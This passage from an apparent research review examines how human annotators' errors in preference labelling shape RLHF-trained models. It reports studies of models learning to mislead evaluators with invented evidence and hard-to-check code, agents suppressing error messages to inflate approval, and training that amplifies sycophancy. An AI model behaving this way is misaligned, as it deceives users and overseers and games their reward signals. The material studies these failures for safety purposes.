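**Hidden test items** are ordinary-looking comparisons to which the developer already knows the answer. They measure accuracy on real work, and planting flawed answers also makes errors more common. In the example above, adding 89 flawed answers to the 1,000 that contained 20 would raise the share of errors to 10%. The ideal annotator would then catch nine of the 20 original errors instead of three, but would wrongly flag about 18 sound answers instead of two. This is worthwhile only if a false approval does considerably more harm than a false alarm. Vigilance experiments provide some support for planting errors, since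 people who trained with frequent signals did better in later tests, even when signals had become rare. The method is untested with annotators reading long answers.

Breaks have the strongest laboratory evidence for restoring attention. Mackworth's participants recovered fully when they rested for half an hour between two half-hour watches, and Hemmerich and colleagues cite later studies in which rest restored attention at least partly. Rewards improved it only briefly. Annotators paid per item lose money when they rest, so developers who want them to take breaks may have to pay for that time.

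Session caps based on the length of a working day are hard to justify. If annotators declined as quickly as Mackworth's participants, most of the loss would occur in the first half-hour, and a four-hour limit would come far too late. They may well decline more slowly, in which case half-hour sessions would waste time on repeated starts. Choosing a sensible cap requires data on how accuracy changes during annotation.

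Repeated items could provide some of that data with little extra work. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a small subset of items instead of checking every judgement. If a developer placed some repeats close together early in the session and others close together near the end, lower consistency on the later repeats would suggest fading attention. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose looking for similar drift in existing data, using timestamps and annotator identifiers where developers have kept them. If no drift remained after allowing for changes in topic, model version and instructions, they would count that as evidence against their hypothesis.

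## Missed errors and reliance on surface features

Even a rested, attentive annotator misses errors, because reading a claim takes seconds and checking it can take minutes. Most claims in a long answer go unchecked, and the annotator has to judge them by surface features, such as how confident the answer sounds.

### How few claims an annotator can check

Suppose an answer makes 40 checkable claims, each takes two minutes to check, and the annotator has five minutes, enough to check two claims. If one of the 40 is false and the annotator picks claims at random, they have a 2/40 = 5% chance of finding it. Ten minutes would raise the chance to 12.5%, and checking every claim would take 80 minutes.

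In a preference comparison, the same five minutes have to cover two answers. If each makes 40 claims and only one of the 80 is false, the chance of finding it is 2.5%. An annotator who doesn't find it chooses on other grounds. Write d for the chance of finding the error, and q for the chance that those other grounds favour the sound answer:

accuracy = d + (1 − d) × q

If annotators detect an error 2.5% of the time (d) and choose the correct answer 50% of the time when they miss it (q), their accuracy is about 51%. If the flawed answer is slightly better presented and q drops to 40%, accuracy falls to 41.5%. The errors also become systematic, because the same presentation sways most annotators.

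Real answers vary widely in how much checking they need. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, collected answers from eleven models to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. The answers averaged 11.3 claims each, and 21% of the claims that the evidence could settle were false. Checking cost about $7.50 per claim, or $85 for an average answer. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), two specialists with the relevant web pages in front of them needed only 10 to 20 seconds to check each claim or action. But each research run by an agent contained about 440 of these, so one audit took one to two and a half hours.

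Annotators can slightly improve their odds of finding an error by choosing which claims to check. An obvious strategy is to start with the claims that directly answer the question. In Niwa and colleagues' data, these made up a quarter of all claims and 28% of the false ones. In the 40-claim example, an annotator who used both checks on the ten main claims would find the error 0.28 × 2/10 = 5.6% of the time, compared with 5% if they picked two claims at random. The errors they found would, however, matter more.

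Experts miss errors too. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims from AI-written research reports on their own subjects. Some of the claims were hidden tests, and four in five of these contained an error the researchers had planted. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly, although they knew their full pay depended on passing hidden tests.

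Some claims go unchecked because the annotator never reads them. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text of 1,000 pairs of answers, so annotators had to move the mouse over the words to read them. Annotators skipped more words towards the end of an answer, especially in the one they rejected, which suggests they often decided partway through. They went back to the answer they eventually chose in 38% of cases and to the rejected one in 25%. The answers averaged under 150 words, so annotators may well skip more of a long report. Those who read less did not disagree with one another more often, but two people who skip the same ending can agree on the wrong choice.

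### Crowd annotators against a model with a search engine

A model can look up far more claims than a person can. *Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compares crowd annotators with SAFE, a system that splits an answer into single facts and has a language model check each one with Google searches. On about 16,000 facts that the crowd had labelled, SAFE reached the same verdict 72% of the time. The researchers then settled a random 100 of the disagreements themselves, with full internet access, and sided with SAFE in 76 cases and with the crowd in 19. Even if every shared verdict was right, the crowd's accuracy would be about 77% and SAFE's about 93%.

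The comparison favoured the model, because the crowd annotators had worked from preset Wikipedia pages while SAFE and the researchers could search the web. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had three annotators with full internet access check 786 facts from biographies, and SAFE matched the majority verdict 84% of the time. The study treats the human majority as correct, so it cannot show whether SAFE is better than people, but it suggests that the 93% was too high.

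Automatic checkers also have trouble with harder material. On claims from research reports, Huang and colleagues found that the checker SAFE scored 27.5 percentage points below their system, which searches more widely and asks follow-up questions about each document. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) describes an audit of another checker, VeriScore. Where two human auditors agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of its "supported" verdicts but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones, so a claim that such a checker flags may be correct.

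Crowdworkers and models both do worse when they have to find errors in a whole text. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, researchers reviewed samples of the errors marked by crowdworkers and models, and judged 45.3% of the crowdworkers' marks and 49.5% of the models' marks correct. Crowdworkers do poorly partly because of inattention. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two models passed an attention check that was meant to be easy to see, but only 24% of crowdworkers did.

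### Confident tone

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether a model's tone affects how many errors people notice. The researchers varied the tone with hidden instructions. One told the model to answer "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another told it to sound cautious and uncertain. Crowdworkers then marked whether each of 1,500 outputs contained various kinds of error. The researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves, because the instructions might also have changed how many errors the outputs contained.

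Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was wider for assertive outputs and narrower for cautious ones. They also judged cautious outputs to contain more factual errors than ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. The cautious outputs tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

These annotators were not simply careless. In an earlier experiment by the same team, annotators correctly marked down an answer to the wrong prompt more than 97% of the time. Factual errors lowered the overall scores they gave much less than refusals did, probably because a refusal is obvious at a glance. *Style Over Substance* (2025) similarly reports that, among deliberately flawed answers, those with factual errors received better ratings than those that were too short or ungrammatical. Scoring accuracy separately from other qualities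 did not significantly improve the crowd's judgements, which makes sense if annotators care about accuracy but haven't checked it.

Hosking and colleagues used models from 2023 and judged the annotators' accuracy themselves. Current models make fewer and subtler errors, which should make annotators rely more on tone, but the experiment would have to be repeated to confirm this.

### Length

Early work on length mostly examined trained models. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only length. On one dataset, the resulting model beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, versus 58% after ordinary RLHF. But AI raters stood in for people in those comparisons, so the results provide little evidence about human raters.

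*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about people. Practising lawyers compared legal documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had been instructed to write at an excellent, good or intermediate level. The better document was almost always longer, so the researchers kept the excellent version of each pair, had the model rewrite the weaker one to be longer, and asked 12 of the lawyers to judge again. Across 300 comparisons, the excellent version's share of choices fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

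To estimate how much of the original preference came from length, Yang and colleagues assumed that length helps the longer document exactly as much as it hurts the shorter one. Writing L for the effect of length and Q for everything else:

before = 50% + Q + L

after = 50% + Q − L

This gives L = 13.3 points and Q = 7.0 points, so length accounts for about two-thirds of the original advantage over a coin toss. The estimate is imprecise, and rewriting may have added useful analysis as well as words.

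The lawyers' speed suggests they used length as a shortcut. Half of the original pairs differed by roughly 600 words or more, yet the median comparison took 1.92 minutes, enough time to read about 460 words at 240 words a minute. Each document appeared in two of a lawyer's comparisons, which saved some reading, but many lawyers must have skimmed. A bigger gap in length did not make them more likely to pick the better document, so they may have noticed which document was longer without considering how much longer it was.

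Length also strongly affects people's votes on answers to research questions, where *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) estimates that differences in length shifted the win rate by 21.4 percentage points. *SciArena* (2025) reports a weaker effect on its site for comparing answers about scientific literature, with a weight on length of 0.141, compared with 0.25 on the general site Chatbot Arena.

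### Formatting and citations

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now called Arena, ranks models by the votes of users who compare two answers side by side. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, recalculated its ranking in 2024 to allow for style. They added terms to the Bradley-Terry formula for length, headers, bold text and lists. With length alone it becomes:

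P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(s(A) − s(B) + γ × z)

z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Here, s is each model's strength apart from style, and γ measures how much voters favour length. Dividing by the total length makes 20 extra words count for much more in a 40-word answer than in a 520-word one.

After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. Length had a much larger effect than headers, bold text or lists.

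Citations can also make an answer look reliable to someone who doesn't open them. In *Search Arena* (2025), a study of votes on answers from models with web search, irrelevant citations raised an answer's appeal almost as much as citations that supported a claim (0.27 against 0.29 on the Bradley-Terry scale). However, voters on *SciArena* preferred citations that matched the text, and *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* found that people penalised answers whose citations did not match the reference list. Readers can spot that kind of mismatch without opening the source, but they have to read the source to check whether it supports a claim.

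### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, for example by agreeing with a user who is wrong. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues looked for its origins in human preferences. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and used the comparisons to predict which answer people had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors, though no feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

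For each of 266 common misconceptions, Sharma and colleagues showed crowdworkers two replies to a user who believed it. One reply corrected the mistake and explained why it was wrong, while the other agreed persuasively. Five people judged each pair and could not look anything up. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The annotators were not the users who held the false belief, so flattery cannot explain why they sometimes chose the reply that agreed with it. They probably found that reply convincing.

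Later work suggests that people's preference for agreement is weaker than this history implies. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a model judge whether the user's claim was valid and how much each answer agreed with it. The figures below are the percentage of comparisons in which people chose the answer that agreed more with the claim, minus the percentage in which they chose the one that agreed less.

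| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (used by Sharma and colleagues) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, both answers most often agreed with the user equally. Much of the remaining preference was for agreeing with users who were right, which is what an annotator should want. Chatbot Arena is the worrying exception, with a 23.4-point preference for agreeing with invalid moral claims. Its voters are ordinary users judging replies to their own prompts, so flattery could well play a part. The three datasets also differ in their instructions and content, and we cannot tell from this comparison which difference matters.

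### When a preference for style is an error

Preferring a longer or better-formatted answer can be reasonable. A list may be easier to use, and a longer legal memo may cover an exception that a shorter one leaves out. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) shows how this can produce a misleading correlation between length and score. AI raters gave higher scores to longer answers to the same question, but models that wrote more than twice as much as others scored no higher overall, because the raters were rewarding answers that met more of the marking criteria. People may sometimes favour longer answers for the same reason.

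Longer answers contain more mistakes. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths, and the share of correct claims fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500. If the number of claims grows in proportion to length, the longer biography has nearly five times as many true claims and nearly nine times as many false ones. A reader might reasonably still prefer the longer biography, but an annotator who hasn't noticed the false claims can't weigh them against the additional true ones.

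A choice based on surface features can fairly be called an error if the annotator would change it after learning what they had missed. An annotator who picks a confident answer because they mistakenly believe it is accurate has made an error by their own standards, whereas picking the neater of two correct answers expresses a preference.

Studies of existing votes cannot apply this test. Models that write longer answers may also write better ones, so adjusting for length can remove real quality along with the bias. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and propose randomised trials. Arena gives the same warning about its later adjustment for how positive an answer sounds. Yang and colleagues improve on this by rewriting documents and having the same lawyers judge both versions of each pair, but the extra text may have had some value.

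A cleaner design adds words known to be useless. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compares an answer with a copy padded mostly with filler and, separately, a complete answer with one cut short. A judge who cares about content should reject the padding and choose the complete answer, while one who goes by length will choose the longer text both times. Of the five AI raters in the study, Claude came closest to judging by content. Researchers could show the same pairs to people. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) uses a related method for vagueness, in which a model rewrites an answer to be more specific at about the same length.

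Studies can also ask questions that have a right answer. Hosking and colleagues asked annotators whether an output contained factual errors, so a wrong answer is a mistake even if the annotator prefers confident prose. This makes their result on tone stronger evidence of error than any of the results on length.

Researchers could also apply the test directly by showing annotators the verified errors in both answers and letting them choose again. OpenAI's experiments with model-written critiques come close to this, because the critiques helped annotators find flaws they had missed on their own.

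## How annotators' errors reach the trained model

A reward model trained on comparisons that contain errors may still rank answers correctly, or it may score worse answers above better ones. The outcome depends partly on how many errors annotators make, but more on whether those errors favour the same kind of output.

### Random errors

Suppose annotators who never slipped would choose A over B with probability p, and slips reverse a share e of all choices at random. A then wins this share of the recorded comparisons:

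observed preference = (1 − e) × p + e × (1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e) × p

If slips reverse fewer than half of annotators' choices, the answer they truly prefer still wins more than half the time. The two answers keep their order, but the gap between their scores shrinks. In the Bradley-Terry model, a true gap of 2 means that answer A beats answer B 88% of the time. If slips reverse a quarter of the choices, A wins only 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.88 = 69% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.8.

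| True gap | Fitted gap, 10% of choices reversed | Fitted gap, 25% reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 2.14 | 1.08 |

Large reward gaps between answers shrink the most. If a quarter of the choices are reversed, even a perfect answer beats a terrible one only 75% of the time, which limits the fitted gap to about 1.1. The reward model then scores a disastrous answer barely lower than a poor one. Developers could compensate by weakening the penalty for drifting from the base model if all gaps shrank by the same factor, but weakening it would not restore the distinctions lost when large gaps shrink more.

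Random errors also make comparisons less informative. If a fraction e of labels is flipped at random, the observed preference is only (1 − 2e) times as far from 50% as the true one. Because statistical uncertainty falls with the square root of the number of labels, a developer needs roughly 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many labels to detect the same difference equally well. That is 1.6 times as many when e is 10%, four times at 25% and 25 times at 40%. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, prove an upper limit on a trained model's error that grows in the same way.

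*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used public dataset from Anthropic, are noise. At that rate, a developer would need about 21 times as many labels as it would with clean data. The paper acknowledges that preferences are subjective, so part of the 39% is probably real disagreement.

### How much noise reward models tolerate

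Experiments confirm that reward models can rank answers fairly well even when many of their training labels contain random errors. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that accuracy on a standard benchmark fell from 84.3% to 80.4% when a quarter of the training labels were random, and to 75.7% when half were. With two options, half of all random labels are correct by chance, so about a quarter of the labels were wrong in the latter case. Accuracy fell most on reasoning and difficult chat questions, where annotators are also more likely to make mistakes.

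Label errors can damage a reward model much more than its accuracy shows. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on HH-RLHF with between 0% and 50% of the labels reversed. Reversing 10% lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. But the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers halved when 16% of labels were reversed for a small model, and when 33% were reversed for a larger one. For small gaps, the formula above gives a halving point of 25%, between these two results.

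Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. The more labels Wu had reversed, the worse the picks were, and when half were reversed, the picks were no better than random. Yet every reward model's own scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer watching those scores would have seen steady improvement. Noise also raised the correlation between score and length from 0.16 to 0.39. Wu judged the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels, so the test cannot detect errors that were already in HH-RLHF.

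Annotators make more mistakes on some pairs of answers than on others. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) argues that the chance of a reversed label depends on the prompt and on how the two answers compare. Wu tested how much this matters by reversing 30% of the labels, either on the most clear-cut pairs or on the closest ones. The reward model stayed largely intact in the first case but was nearly destroyed in the second. The second result probably overstates the danger, because Wu reversed the label on every one of the closest pairs, while annotators who can't tell two answers apart would still get about half of them right.

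Asking annotators to explain their choices may not catch a wrong label either. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 people compared chatbot answers and then justified each choice. In 200 cases, the justification page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They missed 91% of these swaps, and many praised the answer they had just turned down. The page showed only one answer, so a side-by-side display might have helped them notice.

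### What voting can do

Developers can reduce random errors by having several people judge the same pair and taking the majority verdict. If five annotators are each right 75% of the time and err independently, the majority verdict is right about 90% of the time.

In practice the gain from majority voting can be much smaller. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), 475 people judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. Individual judgements were right 75.1% of the time. A majority vote, with an average of 5.5 judgements per sentence, raised this to only 80.6%. The researchers counted ties as "inaccurate", which may have affected the result slightly.

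One likely reason is that items differ in difficulty. Suppose annotators are right 95% of the time on half of the items and 55% of the time on the other half. Their average is still 75%. Taking the majority of five votes raises accuracy to almost 100% on the easy items but to only 59% on the hard ones. Overall accuracy is then 80%, close to what Jain and colleagues found, although many other mixtures would fit as well. If annotators were right only 45% of the time on an item, a majority of five votes would lower accuracy to 41%.

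Annotators may also share the source of an error. Five people who trust the same misleading web page, or consult the same chatbot, provide little more information than one. If this happened on half of the items, and each shared verdict was right 75% of the time, a majority vote of five would raise accuracy to 82% instead of 90%.

Voting does not guarantee high accuracy on hard material. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements on 3,957 items, including unsafe plans by AI agents and deceptive answers. Committees of three people were right 62.5% of the time.

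Even when errors are independent, collecting several votes on the same pair may be a poor use of a training budget. By the formula for random errors, a label with a 25% error rate is worth (1 − 2 × 0.25)² = 0.25 of a clean label, so five such labels on five different pairs are worth 1.25 clean labels. If all five are collected on one pair, their majority vote has an error rate of about 10% and is worth 0.63 of a clean label. Voting makes more sense for test items and reference labels, because each of those has to be right.

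### Systematic errors

Errors that favour one kind of answer can lead the reward model to score a worse answer above a better one. Suppose annotators compare a plain, correct answer with a polished one that contains a flaw. Those who notice the flaw choose the correct answer, and the rest choose the polished one. If 30% notice, the polished answer wins 70% of the time, and the reward model learns to score it about 0.85 higher.

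More labels make the reward model learn this mistake more reliably. The polished answer would usually win between 61% and 79% of 100 comparisons, and between 69% and 71% of 10,000. A majority vote among five annotators per pair would worsen the error, raising the polished answer's share of wins to about 84%.

The polished answer can win even if annotators prefer it only slightly. As before, let d be the chance of noticing the flaw and q the chance of picking the correct answer without noticing it. The correct answer's share of wins, d + (1 − d) × q, is less than half whenever:

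d < (0.5 − q) / (1 − q)

If q is 40%, the polished answer wins unless at least one annotator in six notices the flaw. This threshold matters for any method meant to help annotators. In the first example, where q is zero, raising d from 30% to 45% makes the labels more accurate but leaves the wrong answer ahead. Raising it from 45% to 55% puts the correct answer ahead.

A reward model learns from many comparisons, so its score for a polished answer also depends on how annotators judged other pairs. If annotators usually catch a flaw in other comparisons, the reward model may learn to penalise it in polished answers too.

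### How training amplifies a shared error

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, calculate the effect for the usual objective, which rewards high scores and penalises drift from the base model. In the simplest case, every answer is either polished and wrong or plain and correct, and all answers of one kind get the same score. Their result then becomes:

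odds of a polished answer after training = odds before × exp(k × gap)

Here exp is the exponential function, and k measures how hard training pushes for high scores. Suppose the base model gives the polished answer 10% of the time and the gap is 0.85. Training raises this to 21% if k is 1, 59% if k is 3 and 89% if k is 5. A modest bias in the labels can therefore dominate the model's behaviour. But if the base model gives the polished answer only 0.1% of the time, a k of 3 raises this to just 1.3%.

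Shapira and colleagues apply this to sycophancy. On a substantial share of prompts, reward models scored agreeing with a user's false belief above correcting it. Which response scored higher predicted whether optimisation made a model more or less sycophantic.

### Testing the effect on people

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training can make a model's errors harder for people to catch. They distinguish three rewards: whether an output is correct, whether people approve it under a time limit, and the automatic score used in training, which imitates human approval. If the automatic score misses the same errors that people miss, training could raise approval without improving correctness.

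The experiments used two tasks. In the first, a model chose one of two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, and argued for its choice. A panel of three to five people with no time limit had decided which answers were right. In the second, a model wrote Python programs to solve algorithmic problems. A program counted as correct if it passed all of the benchmark's tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

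Wen and colleagues trained the reading model separately with two reward models, one fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments and the other to votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, instead of using human labels. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The rule's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, almost as high as the correlation of 0.63 between the verdicts of different people.

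For the evaluation, 35 experienced readers had 3 minutes per question, and 10 students with Python experience had 10 minutes per program. Both groups judged outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task, without knowing which model had produced them, and earned more for correct verdicts. The readers could see the passage, but at 240 words a minute they had time to read only about a fifth of it.

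| Training reward | Rise in approval | Annotators' error rate, before and after | False approvals, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. The false approval rates cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the difference between them reflects how convincing the wrong outputs were. In the first row, annotators did worse than chance after the model was trained.

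Annotators tried just as hard on the later outputs but made more mistakes. Readers used the full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on the later outputs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The outputs had changed, however. The reading model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. The programs became harder to read and better at passing the kind of test that people write. One faulty program from the later model passed every test its annotator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the first test the annotator tried.

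As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models directly on correctness. Correctness rose, and false approvals increased much less. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning alone, caused most of the problem.

### Criticism and a failed replication

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found serious problems with the reading task. The training program cut each passage to a few hundred tokens. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward models received only the question, the two answers and the argument, without the passage. Because the language model usually couldn't work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't determine whether it had, sounding plausible was almost the only way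 left to earn more reward.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with Chatbot Arena votes, but used a newer language model, Llama 3.1, and gave both it and the reward model the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they kept Llama 3.1 but again shortened its passages and withheld them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore also depended on other details of the set-up.

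The replication covers only one of the three training rewards and does not repeat the human evaluation. In the programming task, the critics found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code. But they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect there.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say that many companies cut off long texts to save computing power, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. Withholding the passage is a reasonable way to study what happens when nobody checks, but it is an extreme case. A normal reward model can take the source as input even if the annotators only skimmed it, and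 it can learn from the comparisons in which they found the error.

The human results still show that people approved more wrong outputs from these particular models after training, but they are weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. The models also had only 7 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models. A more capable model may earn reward more easily by being right, but its remaining errors may be harder to spot.

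In another experiment, approval and misleading language rose together. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating. In a simulated marketplace, the model also made more unverified claims and more statements that were true but misleading. The evaluators may have noticed the vague language and liked the answers anyway, so this does not show that they overlooked anything.

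### When annotators see only part of the work

An annotator can misjudge an output because they cannot see all the relevant information. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses this problem using the example of an AI agent that installs software while the annotator sees only a log. The agent can add a command that suppresses error messages. If the log does not mention the installation, the annotator has to guess whether the agent never tried to install the software, or tried, failed and hid the error.

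Suppose a successful installation is worth 10, a failure with a visible error −5, and a hidden failure −6, because the user doesn't find out about it. Not trying is worth 0, and half of all attempts succeed. On seeing a silent log, the annotator believes there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure, and so values it at 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6. The two ways of installing then compare as follows:

| Behaviour | True average value | Average value to the annotator |
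|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−5) = 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−6) = 2.0 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−0.6) = 4.7 |

RLHF therefore favours hiding errors, although showing them is better. More labels would not help, because the annotator reasons consistently and makes no careless mistakes. RLHF stops favouring hiding only if the annotator believes that more than five in six silent logs hide a failure. That belief may also become outdated during training, because the share of silent logs that hide failures grows as the agent learns to hide them.

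Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, where the agent earns more approval while people overestimate its work by more. Excessive suspicion causes the opposite problem, which they call overjustification. If the annotator assumes that silence means the agent did nothing, the agent learns to produce a long log that the user doesn't want, to show that it did the work. Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these problems must occur when RLHF settles on behaviour that earns more approval than the best behaviour but is actually worse. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the annotator.

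An annotator who reads only part of a long answer is in a similar position, because the unread part is effectively hidden from them. If they assume it is sound, their rating won't penalize errors there, so training will do little to remove them.

Lang and colleagues also tried including the annotator's beliefs in the reward calculation. This produced the best behaviour in three of four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF failed, one of them by luck. The method requires knowing what the annotator believes about the parts they can't see, although small mistakes about these beliefs sometimes do limited harm. Even perfect knowledge of the beliefs is sometimes not enough. For example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the annotator's choices can't show which they would prefer.

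### Correcting for errors during training

Some corrections change how the training algorithm treats labels. Chowdhury and colleagues propose one for random errors. They mainly apply it to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, but it also works for reward models. Training normally minimises a loss, which is large when the model disagrees with a recorded choice. They replace it with:

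corrected loss = [(1 − e) × loss for the recorded choice − e × loss for the opposite choice] / (1 − 2e)

If e is 25%, this is 1.5 times the first loss minus 0.5 times the second. A label is correct with probability 1 − e and reversed with probability e. Averaging the two cases with these weights cancels the terms for the wrong choice and leaves only the loss for the correct choice. The correction therefore removes the shrinkage on average, but it cannot recover the lost information, so a developer would still need about four times as many labels.

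In experiments with noisy labels on film reviews and HH-RLHF, the corrected loss did better than both ordinary DPO and an older method that adds a small loss for the opposite choice instead of subtracting it. The older method makes the model less confident but leaves some bias. The correction assumes the error rate is known, but in practice developers have to estimate it by trying several values.

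Other methods allow for some labels being more reliable than others. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) adjusts how much each pair counts, using one extra setting that may need tuning for each task. *When Human Preferences Flip* uses each pair's content to estimate the chance that its label is reversed. These methods can reduce the influence of unusual labels, but if most annotators miss the same flaw, the wrong labels are not unusual, and correcting them requires information from outside the labels.

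Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from making a model more sycophantic than the base model. To apply this penalty, a developer has to know about the bias toward agreement in advance and be able to detect it in an answer.

Horter and colleagues' method is more general. It lowers β for choices that a language model flags as possibly biased. In their main test, the simulated labels favoured the biased answer by three to one. When the two answers have equal scores, each label pushes the scores apart in proportion to its β, so the one correct label can outweigh the other three if its β is more than three times theirs.

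On a large test of 29 biases, a model trained this way chose the correct answer 67.6% of the time. The model before training scored 42.4%, and models trained with a fixed β scored about 1.7%. With equal numbers of biased and correct labels, the method reached 82.7%, compared with 47.9% for a fixed β. With five biased labels for every correct one, it still reached 53.5%. Accuracy on a separate test of truthfulness hardly changed.

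The gains depended heavily on the AI judge. For the 21 biases that the judge identified more than 85% of the time, accuracy improved by over 80 points. For the four that it identified less than 55% of the time, accuracy improved by at most one point. Every pair contained one correct answer and one biased answer, so detecting the bias was enough to identify the correct one. Horter and colleagues compared their method only with fixed and random values of β, so their experiment does not show how much the simulated human labels added to the judge's verdicts.

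## Critiques written by a model

A critique is a written description of a specific flaw in an output. Developers can show annotators model-written critiques beside the output. The premise is that confirming a flaw is easier than finding it, so critiques should help most where annotators would recognise an error but lack the time or attention to look for it.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from code. A user asks for a Python function that opens a file only if it is inside the folder "/safedir". ChatGPT's answer works out the file's full path and uses the function `startswith` to check that the path begins with "/safedir". The check looks right, but it also accepts "/safedir_old/passwords.txt", which is in a different folder whose path begins with the same characters. A critic model based on GPT-4 wrote a comment saying that similarly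 named folders could get past the check. An annotator who reads that comment can confirm it in a minute by making up one bad path, instead of having to think of the bad path unprompted.

Some critiques are as hard to check as the answers they criticize. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of asking how to solve climate change. Judging a critique of an answer to that question may require answering complex economic questions, which may in turn depend on predictions about the climate.

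### Finding flaws in summaries

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise summaries of one aspect of a text. One of their texts is a story about a king who turns out to be Steve from the video game Minecraft. A summary of the setting describes a medieval kingdom, and a helpful critique is that it should mention the video game.

In the main experiment, annotators listed as many flaws as they could in summaries based on texts of very roughly 1,500 to 2,800 words. They had no time limit but were told to read only as much of the text as they needed. Some worked alone. Others also saw up to eight critiques from the model, sorted by its own estimate of how helpful each one was, and could adopt any of them with a click and then edit it. The summaries came from the model, from people writing honestly, and from the same people deliberately including a flaw that was hard to spot.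 The people who wrote the misleading summaries recorded the flaw in each, so the researchers could check who found it.

Annotators found the planted flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with critiques written by a model. Both figures have a standard error of about five points, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

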